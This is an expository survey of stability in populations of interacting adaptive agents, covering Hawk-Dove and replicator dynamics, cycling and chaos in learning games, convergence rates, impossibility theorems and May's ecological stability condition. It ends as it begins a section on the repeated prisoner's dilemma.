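# Instability in populations of interacting agents, and what makes agent societies stable

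## What stability means when every agent is part of the others' environment

An agent is a program, robot, animal or person that acts in an environment to pursue a goal or payoff. Agents that share an environment and affect one another over time form an agent society, such as the traders in a market or the deer on a hillside. If the members can adapt, each faces conditions that the others keep changing. Some of these populations settle into a lasting pattern, while others cycle through the same behaviours, drift away from behaviour that worked, or collapse, without any member intending it.

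Biologists studied this problem long before software agents existed. In 1930 R. A. Fisher asked why many species produce males and females in about equal numbers even though most of the males never mate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) retells his answer. When females outnumber males, a male can expect more grandchildren than a female can, so a tendency to produce sons spreads and the surplus of females shrinks. The advantage reverses when males outnumber females. Fitness, the score that determines which agents or strategies survive and multiply, therefore depends on the make-up of the population, which in turn depends on fitness. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price applied similar reasoning to fights between animals, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since applied it to people and programs.

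### Why an agent that improves alone may not improve in company

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a predator and its prey, which meet repeatedly. Suppose the predator learns that the prey drinks at the river at dusk. If the prey never changes its habits, the predator can rely on what it learned from past hunts, and its success rate rises until there is nothing left to learn. But if the prey also learns and starts drinking at noon, the predator's experience of dusk misleads it, and by the time the predator has caught up, the prey may have moved again. Each animal has adapted to behavior that its opponent has since changed. Researchers call this the moving target problem. The prey's new habit is also a case of interference, in which one agent's actions affect another's ability to reach its goal,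 whether or not either agent knows about it.

The same thing undermines proofs in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Proofs that such a learner will settle on the best behaviour assume that the odds of each result from a given action in a given situation stay the same. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that once other agents are also learning, an action can bring different rewards and lead to different next states even when the observed situation looks identical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return may change while its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) stays fixed. Q-learning, for example, is a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note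 in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a single Q-learner will reach an optimal policy under modest conditions, while several Q-learners whose interests partly conflict can cycle and never converge.

Learning can still work without a guarantee. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, reports that learners who ignore one another's adaptation often perform acceptably in practice. A changing opponent can also help an agent learn. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go partly by playing against itself, so that each improvement made the next round harder. The useful question is therefore under what conditions mutual adaptation settles, and what it settles on.

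### Learning, imitation and selection

A population's behaviour can change in three ways, often at very different speeds. An agent may change what it does by learning from its own experience. It may imitate another agent that seems to be doing better, so a behaviour can spread without each agent having to discover it. Or the population may evolve by selection without any individual changing, because agents with high fitness leave more copies and the rest disappear.

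Artificial agents can undergo all of these at once. Hammond and colleagues compare gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train a neural network, to the development of a single organism. In their comparison, the choices developers, customers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban correspond to the forces that determine which organisms survive.

Imitation can change a population in the same way selection does. Suppose each agent picks another at random, compares payoffs, and, if the other earned more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, this rule produces exactly the equation that biologists use for selection. Imitation also shares a limit with selection. Nobody can copy a strategy that nobody plays, so pure imitators cannot recover a lost strategy, although learners that experiment can.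 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another problem with copying success. A strategy may earn more than average only because of the current mix of strategies around it, and that advantage can vanish once many agents adopt it.

Which traits a population favours is a separate question from whether the population settles. Hammond and colleagues distinguish the two in their taxonomy of risks from many interacting AI systems. They describe three kinds of failure: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where people want competition. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures, and two of them matter most here. "Selection pressures" are the forces that favour some traits over others, so a competitive setting might breed deceptive agents. "Destabilising dynamics" are the feedback loops, cycles, chaos and abrupt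 shifts that arise when systems adapt to one another. Either can occur without the other. For example, a market might select for dishonest sellers and then stay dishonest for years, which is a bad but stable outcome.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The standard example of a population that does settle comes from Maynard Smith and Price. Two animals meet over a prize of value V. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until an injury stops it or the rival backs down. A Dove retreats as soon as the rival attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize and an even chance of suffering an injury that costs C, so each expects (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes V and leaves the Dove nothing. Two Doves share the prize. With V = 2 and C = 4 the payoffs are:

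| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 1 |

If pairs form at random and a share x of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk's expected payoff is −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x, and a Dove's is 1 − x. The Hawk's advantage is therefore 1 − 2x, which is the general formula (V − xC)/2 with V = 2 and C = 4. Hawks do better than Doves when they make up less than half the population, and worse when they make up more.

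To turn payoffs into motion we need a rule of change. The usual one is the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. For a strategy i with share xᵢ and payoff fᵢ, in a population whose average payoff is f̄, the equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

With only two strategies, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show, this reduces to x(1 − x) times the payoff difference. For the Hawk-Dove game that gives

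dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

When the share of Hawks, x, is 0.2, a Hawk earns 1.4 and a Dove 0.8, so the share rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096 per unit of time. At x = 0.8, a Hawk earns −0.4 and a Dove 0.2, so the share falls at the same rate. At x = 0.5, both earn 0.5 and the share stops changing. The share moves toward one half from any other starting point where both types are present. This is because x(1 − x) is then positive, so the rate of change has the same sign as 1 − 2x, which is positive below one half and negative above it. Close to one half, the remaining gap halves about every 1.4 units of time.

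The population also stays unchanged at x = 0 and x = 1, but only because the other type is absent and cannot multiply. A single Hawk added to a large population of Doves earns 2 while each Dove earns 1, so Hawks spread.

The balance at one half is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by switching alone. When everyone plays Hawk half the time, each agent earns 0.5. An agent that switched to pure Hawk, pure Dove, or any other mixture would still earn 0.5. Because deviating doesn't lower an agent's payoff, the Nash condition alone doesn't determine whether deviators could accumulate.

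A stricter concept closes the gap. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, define an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that no mutant can outperform once the whole population is using it. The formal test has two parts. Against the established strategy, a mutant must earn less than the established strategy itself earns, or at most the same. If the two tie, the established strategy must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against its own kind. In the Hawk-Dove game every mutant ties, so everything hangs on the second part. Take a mutant that plays Hawk with probability y. The established half-and-half strategy earns 1.5 − 2y against it, and the mutant earns 1 − 2y² against its own kind. The difference is 2(y − 0.5)², which is positive for every y except one half. Every mutant therefore loses ground as it becomes more common. (The same holds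 if half the agents are lifelong Hawks and half lifelong Doves. Biologists then speak of an evolutionarily stable state of the population.)

### Cycles, drift and collapse

The return to one half depends as much on the gradual rule of change as on the payoffs. Suppose instead that all agents compare Hawk with Dove at the same moment and all switch to whichever is paying more. From x = 0.4, everyone becomes a Hawk. Hawks now earn −1 while a Dove would earn 0, so everyone becomes a Dove. Doves earn 1 while a Hawk would earn 2, so everyone becomes a Hawk again. This is a cycle, a recurring sequence of behaviours in which each state makes the next one advantageous. The payoffs and the equilibrium are unchanged, but the population never reaches the equilibrium, and its members average 0 over the cycle instead of the 0.5 they would earn at equilibrium. The gradual rule avoids this cycle, but Hofbauer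 and Sigmund present a general result that every reasonable process of adaptation fails, in some games, to lead to a Nash equilibrium.

Neutral drift is random change in the shares of strategies that earn the same payoff. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied it in groups of language models that had to name an object, with no reward for any name. The listener treats the word it receives as evidence and becomes more likely to choose that word later, so a chance choice can grow into a consensus. In Tanaka's mathematical model, a perfectly undecided population moves towards one word only because speakers send one sampled word at a time. It would stay undecided if they could transmit their whole range of inclinations. Drift is strongest in small populations, while a large one can follow a preference too weak to notice in any member. When eight copies of GPT-4o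 chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 copies a slight bias towards "Cat" consistently decided the result.

Collapse is a rapid loss of cooperation, of a shared resource or of the population itself. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting brings a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent's best individual choice leaves the group worse off than cooperation would. Nowak and May put such players on a square grid, where each played only with its neighbours. In one run that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, the payoff was 1.1 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for mutual defection and 2.8 for defecting against a cooperator. Scattered defectors took over the entire grid by the sixth generation.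 When the 2.8 was cut to 1.2 and the other payoffs were unchanged, cooperators and defectors coexisted, and some patches switched back and forth between the two. Defection was still the better choice in any single encounter, but a defector gained less from the cooperators next to it.

### Four things called stability

"Stable" can refer to any of four properties of a population, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

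Stability can mean that no player gains by changing strategy alone, which is the Nash condition. This condition only concerns incentives at the equilibrium itself, so the equilibrium may not survive a small disturbance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which a settled strategy earns 1 against everyone. A newcomer also earns 1 against settled players, but 2 against another newcomer. A population of settled players is in Nash equilibrium because a lone switcher gains nothing. But a lone switcher loses nothing either, so nothing pushes it out, and once a second newcomer appears, the two earn more on average than the settled players.

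Stability may mean that a population returns to its original state after a disturbance. Hofbauer and Sigmund split this into two requirements: the population must stay close to that state after a small disturbance, and it must eventually return to it. An evolutionarily stable strategy meets both requirements under the replicator equation, but only for small disturbances. A large enough invasion can move the population to a different equilibrium.

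A third usage comes from engineering. Chli, de Wilde and colleagues (2003), in *Stability of multi-agent systems*, call a system stable when its state has converged to an equilibrium distribution, so that the probability of finding it in each condition no longer changes. This definition suits software populations that are always subject to chance, but it allows a great deal of movement. For example, a market with a constant one-in-ten chance of panic each day, and calm otherwise, is stable in this sense.

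Finally, they may mean that performance fluctuates little. The opposite is volatility, which is how often and how far an agent's fitness changes over the course of evolution. Steady scores are weak evidence of steady behaviour. Under neutral drift, a population's strategies can be completely replaced while every member's payoff stays constant, so the payoffs don't show whether the population has lost strategies it will need later. A population that reliably recovers from shocks can also perform very unevenly if the shocks come quickly.

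### Stable populations that fail

None of these properties guarantees that the agents get what they want. An example is the prisoner's dilemma with the milder payoffs: 1.2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1.1 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If agents meet at random across the whole population instead of meeting only their neighbours, defectors always earn 0.1 more than cooperators, so under the replicator equation any mixture ends in universal defection. In that state, no player gains by deviating, and a few stray cooperators would die out. The long-run probability of finding the population there approaches one, and every member earns 0.1 in every round without fluctuation. Universal defection is therefore stable in all four senses, but it gives each agent only one eleventh of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

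In the simulations reported in *Stability of Evolving Multi-Agent Systems* (De Wilde and Briscoe, 2011), populations that were stuck far from the best solution were as stable as populations that had found it. Each population began with 300 software agents, and an agent's fitness measured how closely it matched a user's request. Without mutation, the populations showed no instability, but they stayed near where they started, and their fittest members reached only 5 to 10 per cent of the maximum possible fitness. Populations with a mutation rate between 10 and 60 per cent also showed no instability, and they found the best solution.

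The Hawk-Dove population is stable, but its members do poorly. At the balance point, a quarter of all meetings are fights between two Hawks, and the average payoff is 0.5. A population of Doves would average 1, but it cannot keep Hawks out. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that a mixed strategy of this kind is the likely outcome of symmetric contests, in which nothing distinguishes the two rivals. Now suppose that both rivals can see who reached the prize first, and that the first to arrive plays Hawk while the latecomer plays Dove. A latecomer that attacks anyway earns −1 instead of 0, and a first arrival that holds back earns 1 instead of 2, so neither gains by breaking the rule, and nobody fights. An agent that arrives first half the time averages 1, twice what it earned before, although the prize and the harm from injury are unchanged. The rule is a simple institution, meaning a rule,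 record or sanction that changes what agents can do or what they gain or lose by doing it. With this rule, the population comes close to what one would want from a stable society, which returns to its pattern of behaviour after small disturbances and whose members keep reaching their goals.

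## Learners playing rock-paper-scissors: why adaptation can go in circles

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is one of the earliest formal models of learning in games. Each player counts the moves its opponent has made so far, treats those counts as the odds of the opponent's next move, and plays whatever would earn the most against those odds. This works well against an opponent with fixed habits. Julia Robinson proved the same year that when both players use it in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the proportions in which they have played their moves approach a Nash equilibrium.

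In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which those proportions never settle. One version has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose evenly among their three moves, and each then earns 1 on average. Suppose they start at Top and Centre. The column player has seen only Top, so it switches to Right, which pays 2 against Top. Once the row player has seen enough of Right, it switches to Middle, which pays 2 against Right. The column player then switches to Left, the row player to Bottom, the column player to Centre, and the row player back to Top. Each stage lasts longer than the one before, because a player must see enough of the new move to outweigh everything it saw before. If players stay put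 when two moves look equally good, the first five stages last 1, 3, 9, 24 and 63 rounds. The stages grow in proportion to the total number of rounds played, so each new stage is long enough to keep the running proportions of moves from settling.

While cycling, the players get a combined payoff of 3 from every pairing they visit, compared with an average of 2 at equilibrium, because the cycle skips the three pairings in which both get nothing.

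### Rock-paper-scissors in a large population

A whole population can cycle in the same way. Suppose its members meet at random to play rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of a for a win, −b for a loss and 0 for a tie. Let r, p and s be the shares that play rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its expected payoff is a·s − b·p. The expected payoff is a·r − b·s for paper and a·p − b·r for scissors. The average payoff across the population is (a − b)(rp + ps + sr).

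To find out whether the population approaches the even mixture, follow the product of the three shares, P = r·p·s. It peaks at 1/27 at the even mixture and falls to zero when any strategy disappears. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Under the replicator equation, that sum is the three strategies' payoffs added together, minus three times the average payoff, so

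(1/P) dP/dt = (a − b)[1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)].

The shares sum to 1, so the square bracket equals half of (r − p)² + (p − s)² + (s − r)². This is zero at the even mixture and positive everywhere else, so whether P rises or falls depends only on the sign of a − b. If the gain from a win is larger than the loss from a defeat, P rises and the population spirals in to the even mixture. If the two are equal, P never changes and the population circles forever. If the loss is larger, P falls and the population spirals out towards the edge, where strategies are close to extinction.

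If the shares are 0.5 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, the product P is 0.03 and the bracket is 0.07. With a = 2 and b = 1, paper earns 0.8 and the other two earn 0.1 each, while the average is 0.31. Paper grows, rock and scissors shrink, and P rises at a rate of 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021. Paper also grows at the others' expense with a = b = 1 and with a = 1 and b = 2, so the population moves round the circle in the same direction in all three cases. However, P stays at 0.03 in the second case and falls at a rate of 0.0021 in the third.

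Rewriting rock's payoff as ½(a − b)(1 − r) + ½(a + b)(s − p) shows why the balance of wins and defeats matters. The first term depends only on how rare rock is. When a exceeds b, this term rewards rare strategies, which pulls the population back to an even mixture, but when b exceeds a, it penalizes them. The second term drives the chase, since rock does well when there are more scissors than paper.

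When a equals b, the even mixture meets only half of Hofbauer and Sigmund's definition of stability. The population stays near it after a small disturbance but never returns, because the disturbance has moved it to a different loop. When b exceeds a, the population spends longer and longer close to all-rock, then all-paper, then all-scissors. A finite population will eventually lose a strategy this way. If the last scissors player disappears, nothing left can beat paper, so paper takes over. Neutral drift can also eliminate a strategy when a equals b, but more slowly.

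Settling does not always benefit the members. With a = 2 and b = 1, the even mixture gives them their highest possible average payoff, 1/3. With a = 1 and b = 2, it gives them their lowest, −1/3, and they do better on average near the edge, where most meetings are harmless ties.

A stable limit cycle is one that a system returns to after being disturbed. The loops in this model lack that property, and the ordinary replicator equation cannot produce a stable limit cycle with three strategies. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, found that random payoffs can produce one. In their model, payoffs change randomly each generation, and each change affects everyone at once, as a bad harvest might. This noise favours the rarer of two strategies, and in rock-paper-scissors it can create a stable limit cycle even though it has no bias towards any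 outcome.

### Gradient steps and looking ahead

The replicator equation describes smooth motion, but a computer program learns in separate steps, and the steps themselves can push it outwards. Consider two learners, one choosing a number x and the other a number y. The first earns xy and the second earns −xy. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. The first learner's payoff rises by y for each unit of x, so it moves x in the direction of y. The second moves y in the direction opposite to x. If both take a step of size 0.1 at the same moment, their new positions are

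x′ = x + 0.1y and y′ = y − 0.1x.

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²). If the learners start at x = 1 and y = 0, one step takes them to x = 1 and y = −0.1, and the squared distance from equilibrium rises from 1 to 1.01. After 100 steps it is 2.7 times its starting value. Smaller steps slow the escape but don't prevent it. With steps of 0.01, the same length of time takes 1,000 steps, and the squared distance still grows by about 10 per cent.

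An extragradient step fixes this. Each learner makes a tentative move, works out which direction would improve its payoff from there, then returns to its starting point and moves in that direction. From x = 1 and y = 0, the tentative position is again x = 1 and y = −0.1. There the first learner would gain by reducing x, because y is negative, so the real step takes x to 1 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.99 and y to −0.1. The squared distance is 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, and every later step multiplies it by 0.9901 again. After 100 steps, 37 per cent of the original squared distance remains.

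The geometry explains the difference. At every point, the direction in which the learners want to move is at right angles to the line joining them to equilibrium. A straight step in that direction runs along the tangent of a circle, so it ends slightly outside the circle. At the tentative point the preferred direction has already turned, and it now leans slightly inwards. This inward lean takes about 2 per cent off the squared distance, while the movement along the tangent adds 1 per cent. (A learner that acts on old information gets a direction that leans outwards, which is one way in which delay causes oscillation.)

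*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows that both results hold for a class of contests like this one. Learners move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate when they step simultaneously, and approach it at a geometric rate when they use small enough extragradient steps. Learners that take turns stay within bounds without converging, although the average of their positions approaches equilibrium. This matters in practice because engineers train generative adversarial networks by setting one neural network to generate images and another to tell them from real ones.

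In at least one game, people cycle even when they look ahead. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, had groups play the Mod Game, a many-player relative of rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups fell into regular cycles, although economists had argued that such reasoning would calm the dynamics or speed up convergence. Players reasoned about two steps ahead and gained roughly another half-step with each session. Foresight may work differently for extragradient learners because they use it to make a small correction to a small step, while these players used it to jump ahead of one another.

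### Average play and play itself

Robinson's theorem concerns the proportions in which players have used their moves over the whole game, and many later results are also about averages. These results usually use regret, which is the extra payoff per round that a player would have earned by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. If both players in a zero-sum game use rules that drive regret to zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. This can happen even if the strategies they use from round to round never converge.

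Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved this for a large family of rules. A player using one of these rules keeps a running total of what each move would have earned, and chooses the mixture of moves that does best on those totals after subtracting a penalty for lopsided mixtures. One choice of penalty yields the replicator equation. In continuous time, the player's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/t, whatever its opponents do. Yet if the game is zero-sum and has an equilibrium that uses every move, play from almost any starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties.

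The proof uses the differences in each player's running totals as coordinates. In these coordinates, a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, like an incompressible fluid, so it cannot shrink to a single point. A conserved quantity also keeps the cloud within bounds. For two replicator learners playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors, that quantity depends only on the product of their six probabilities, much like P in the population. Motion that preserves volume and stays within bounds must keep returning close to where it has been.

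Players abandon any moves that aren't part of any equilibrium and cycle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses one move in it. The recurrence also occurs in networks where each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, provided the network has an equilibrium in which each player uses every available move.

A player who rotates strictly through rock, paper and scissors uses each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium mix, but an opponent who notices the pattern will win every round. Averages can mislead in larger groups too. In the El Farol bar problem, a standard model of crowding, each person wants to go to a bar only if less than a certain share of the population goes, such as 60 per cent. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* recounts that average attendance in simulations reliably converges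 to the equilibrium level, while nightly attendance can remain volatile. If attendance alternates between 20 and 100 per cent of the population, it averages 60 per cent, but on the full nights everyone would rather have stayed at home.

Play that never settles can also become impossible to predict. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two rock-paper-scissors players, each adjusting its own probabilities by the replicator equation. The game was standard except that a tie gave ε to one player and −ε to the other. With ε = 0, the motion was regular. With ε = 0.5, some starting points led to chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. In one chaotic run, the first player began with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.49 for rock, paper and scissors, and the second with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The measured growth rate implies that the gap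 between two nearly identical histories doubled about every 11 units of time. When the first player began at 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45 instead, the motion was regular. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that it was impossible to tell in advance which kind a given starting point would produce.

Each player's long-run average payoff was exactly what the equilibrium would have given it, although its payoffs varied more widely. Sato and colleagues see chaos as a natural outcome for capable learners. An opponent can predict a regular cycle and exploit it, so such a cycle should not survive among players able to do this. Chaotic play is hard to predict, as is the random play of a Nash equilibrium. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up in one or the other.

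### Which rules converge, and how fast

Even averages can take a very long time to settle. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that, under fictitious play in a zero-sum game, the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. The usual measure of distance is the total that the two players could gain by replying perfectly to each other's average play. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that the conjecture holds for a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. But Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game in which the distance shrinks only as fast as t^(−1/3). Unlike an earlier counterexample, Wang's does not depend on an adversary choosing how the players break ties.

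Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that the power can be arbitrarily close to zero. They start from rock-paper-scissors and build each larger game out of the one before. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they obtain a game in which the distance shrinks as t^(−1/k), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10^k times as many rounds. That is 1,000 times as many for k = 3, where each player has 11 moves, and ten billion times as many for k = 10, where each player has 116. Robinson's guarantee still holds in these games, but it is little help in predicting what a player will see in any realistic number of rounds.

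The main results showing that play itself converges also concern zero-sum games, and *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reviews them. Under multiplicative weights, the step-by-step counterpart of the replicator equation, only the average of play over time converges. Play itself converges under extragradient and "optimistic" methods. An optimistic learner skips the tentative move used in extragradient methods and instead uses its last two observations to guess what its opponent will do next. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends the fast convergence of optimistic learning to harmonic games, another class in which players' interests conflict.

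A rule that converges on average can also be converted into one whose play converges. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence* (2026) builds on a 2025 method that divides the game into phases. In each phase, the learner runs the original rule in the background, plays close to the running average of its recommendations, and then feeds the results back to the rule. The play approaches equilibrium because the running average does. With this method, a learner that sees only the payoff of the move it made approaches equilibrium at a rate of about T^(−1/4) after T rounds, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds. For learners that also see their opponent's moves, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) achieves a rate of t^(−1/2) after t rounds, so halving the error takes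 four times as many.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

All of these guarantees depend on the kind of game. Two theorems, each under particular assumptions, explain why nobody has found a natural rule that works in every game.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study "uncoupled" learning rules, under which a player may react to its own payoffs and to what everyone is currently doing, but not to the other players' payoffs. Most learning rules are uncoupled, since it is much easier to observe what others do than why they do it. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game of a certain family. The family contains every game sufficiently close to a particular game, and each game in it has exactly one Nash equilibrium. The result is limited to smooth, deterministic rules that work in continuous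 time and respond only to current strategies, and to convergence in which small disturbances near equilibrium die away exponentially. It does not assume that the players are rational or even trying to earn more.

One of their examples has three players with two moves each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each move half the time. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability shifts, to 0.51 for instance, while the other two stay at one half. A convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest at 0.51 in this second game. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs, so player 1 must also rest at 0.51 in the first game instead of returning to one half. The same argument applies to players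 2 and 3, so no player directly corrects its own deviations. The rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink must then add up to zero, but stability would require every disturbance to shrink.

There are several ways around the theorem. Uncoupled rules converge in zero-sum games and some other special families of games, where a player can infer something about the others' payoffs from their own. Some uncoupled rules stay near equilibrium most of the time but leave it infinitely often. Others reach a correlated equilibrium, in which players condition their moves on a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously suggest a conservation law, under which the coordination has to come from either the equilibrium or the learning rule.

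Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the requirement that rules be uncoupled, so a player may know everything about the game. Their rules are still deterministic and continuous, depend only on the current strategies, and leave the players at rest at every Nash equilibrium. They prove that in some game with two players and three moves each, no such rule converges to the set of equilibria. This strict form of convergence requires a continuous quantity that falls along every path outside the equilibria and has the same value at all equilibria that connect to one another.

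In this game, the equilibria form a closed loop. If every path ran steadily downhill to the loop, the space of all possible strategies would have to match a narrow band around the loop in a topological sense. That is impossible because the band has a hole and the space does not.

A loop of equilibria requires a numerical coincidence in the payoffs, which almost all games lack. In games without one, players can converge by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. However, they must first compute that equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can do this for every game. The theorem also does not apply to rules that involve chance. Players who jump to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of games in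 which no deterministic rule converges, in the strict sense, even to the set of approximate equilibria. A randomly drawn game has a nonzero chance of belonging to this set. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the paper's numerical results cover approximations in which a player could still gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that computation is the obstacle to convergence in ordinary games. They conjecture that if players could quickly compute each step of a rule that converges in every game, there would be a fast method for computing Nash equilibria, even if the rule took exponentially many steps to converge. They prove this for two families of rules and show why standard methods of proof are unlikely to settle the general case.

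### Does size make learning less stable?

The theorems show that failure is possible but say little about how common it is. Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, looked at typical games by generating payoffs at random. Their players use a rule that experimental economists have fitted to human behaviour. Each player keeps a score Q for each move and updates it by

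new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's expected payoff against the opponent's current mixture.

The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(βQ). α sets how fast the player forgets. At α = 0.01, a payoff loses half its weight in 69 rounds. β sets how strongly the player favours moves with high scores.

Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated games in which each of two players had 50 moves. Play tended to reach a fixed point when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. When they had long memories and their payoffs were less opposed, play tended to cycle or become chaotic. In the most complex runs, a player would use a move often for a while and then almost never, with probabilities as low as 10^(−72). Total payoffs had quiet periods and sudden bursts, as prices in financial markets do. A third regime had a huge number of fixed points, so where the players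 ended up depended on where they began.

Zero-sum games are stable here because the learners forget, whereas Mertikopoulos and colleagues found endless cycles without forgetting. With perfect memory (α = 0), the rule behaves like the replicator equation. Forgetting adds a steady pull towards the even mixture, which damps the cycles. As a result, the resting point is usually a compromise between the best reply and an even mixture, and so not a Nash equilibrium.

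*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even in games with two players and two moves each. That chaos had only a few dimensions, so an observer might still learn to predict it. With many moves, chaos can have so many dimensions that no realistic amount of data would be enough to find the pattern. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method.

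Learning is less likely to settle when there are more players. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to any number of players. In their three-player examples with 20 moves each, play settled at α = 0.1, followed a limit cycle at α = 0.038, and was chaotic at 0.037 and 0.01. For games with very many moves, they then calculated the range of conditions under which learning reliably reaches a single fixed point, and found that it shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. They had to rely on calculation because the simulations become enormous. With ten players and ten moves each, the payoff table alone has a hundred billion entries.

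These are games in which everyone affects everyone else and the payoffs have no pattern beyond their correlation. Under other conditions, having more players can help. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies random games with at least one pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. With more than three players, no simple rule reaches such an equilibrium in every game that has one. But when there are many players relative to the number of moves, a simple rule reaches one in all but a small fraction of these games. Under this rule, each player randomly either switches to a best reply or keeps their current move. The random pauses let players move one at a time, which breaks the cycles that arise when everyone reacts at once.

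A result from ecology gives a clearer idea of what it is about size that causes trouble. In 1972 Robert May considered n species resting at an equilibrium. Left alone, each species recovers from a small disturbance at a rate of 1. Any other species affects it with probability C, and the strengths of these effects are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. When n is large, the equilibrium is almost certainly stable if

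σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side exceeds 1.

Suppose σ is 0.2 and each species affects one in ten of the others. With 200 species, the left side is 0.2 × √20 = 0.89, and the equilibrium is stable. With 300, it is 0.2 × √30 = 1.10, and a small disturbance will grow. nC is the number of other species that affect each one, and when σ is 0.2 its limit is 25. If each of the 300 species responds to only 15 others, the left side falls to 0.77 and the equilibrium is stable again. By this condition, a population can grow indefinitely and remain stable as long as the number of neighbours affecting each member stays below the limit.

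## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: how cooperation drifts and then collapses

In rock-paper-scissors, selection keeps the population changing. A cooperative population can instead collapse after a long period in which selection has no effect on it. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet for many rounds. In each round, both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 each, so a pair does best by cooperating in every round.

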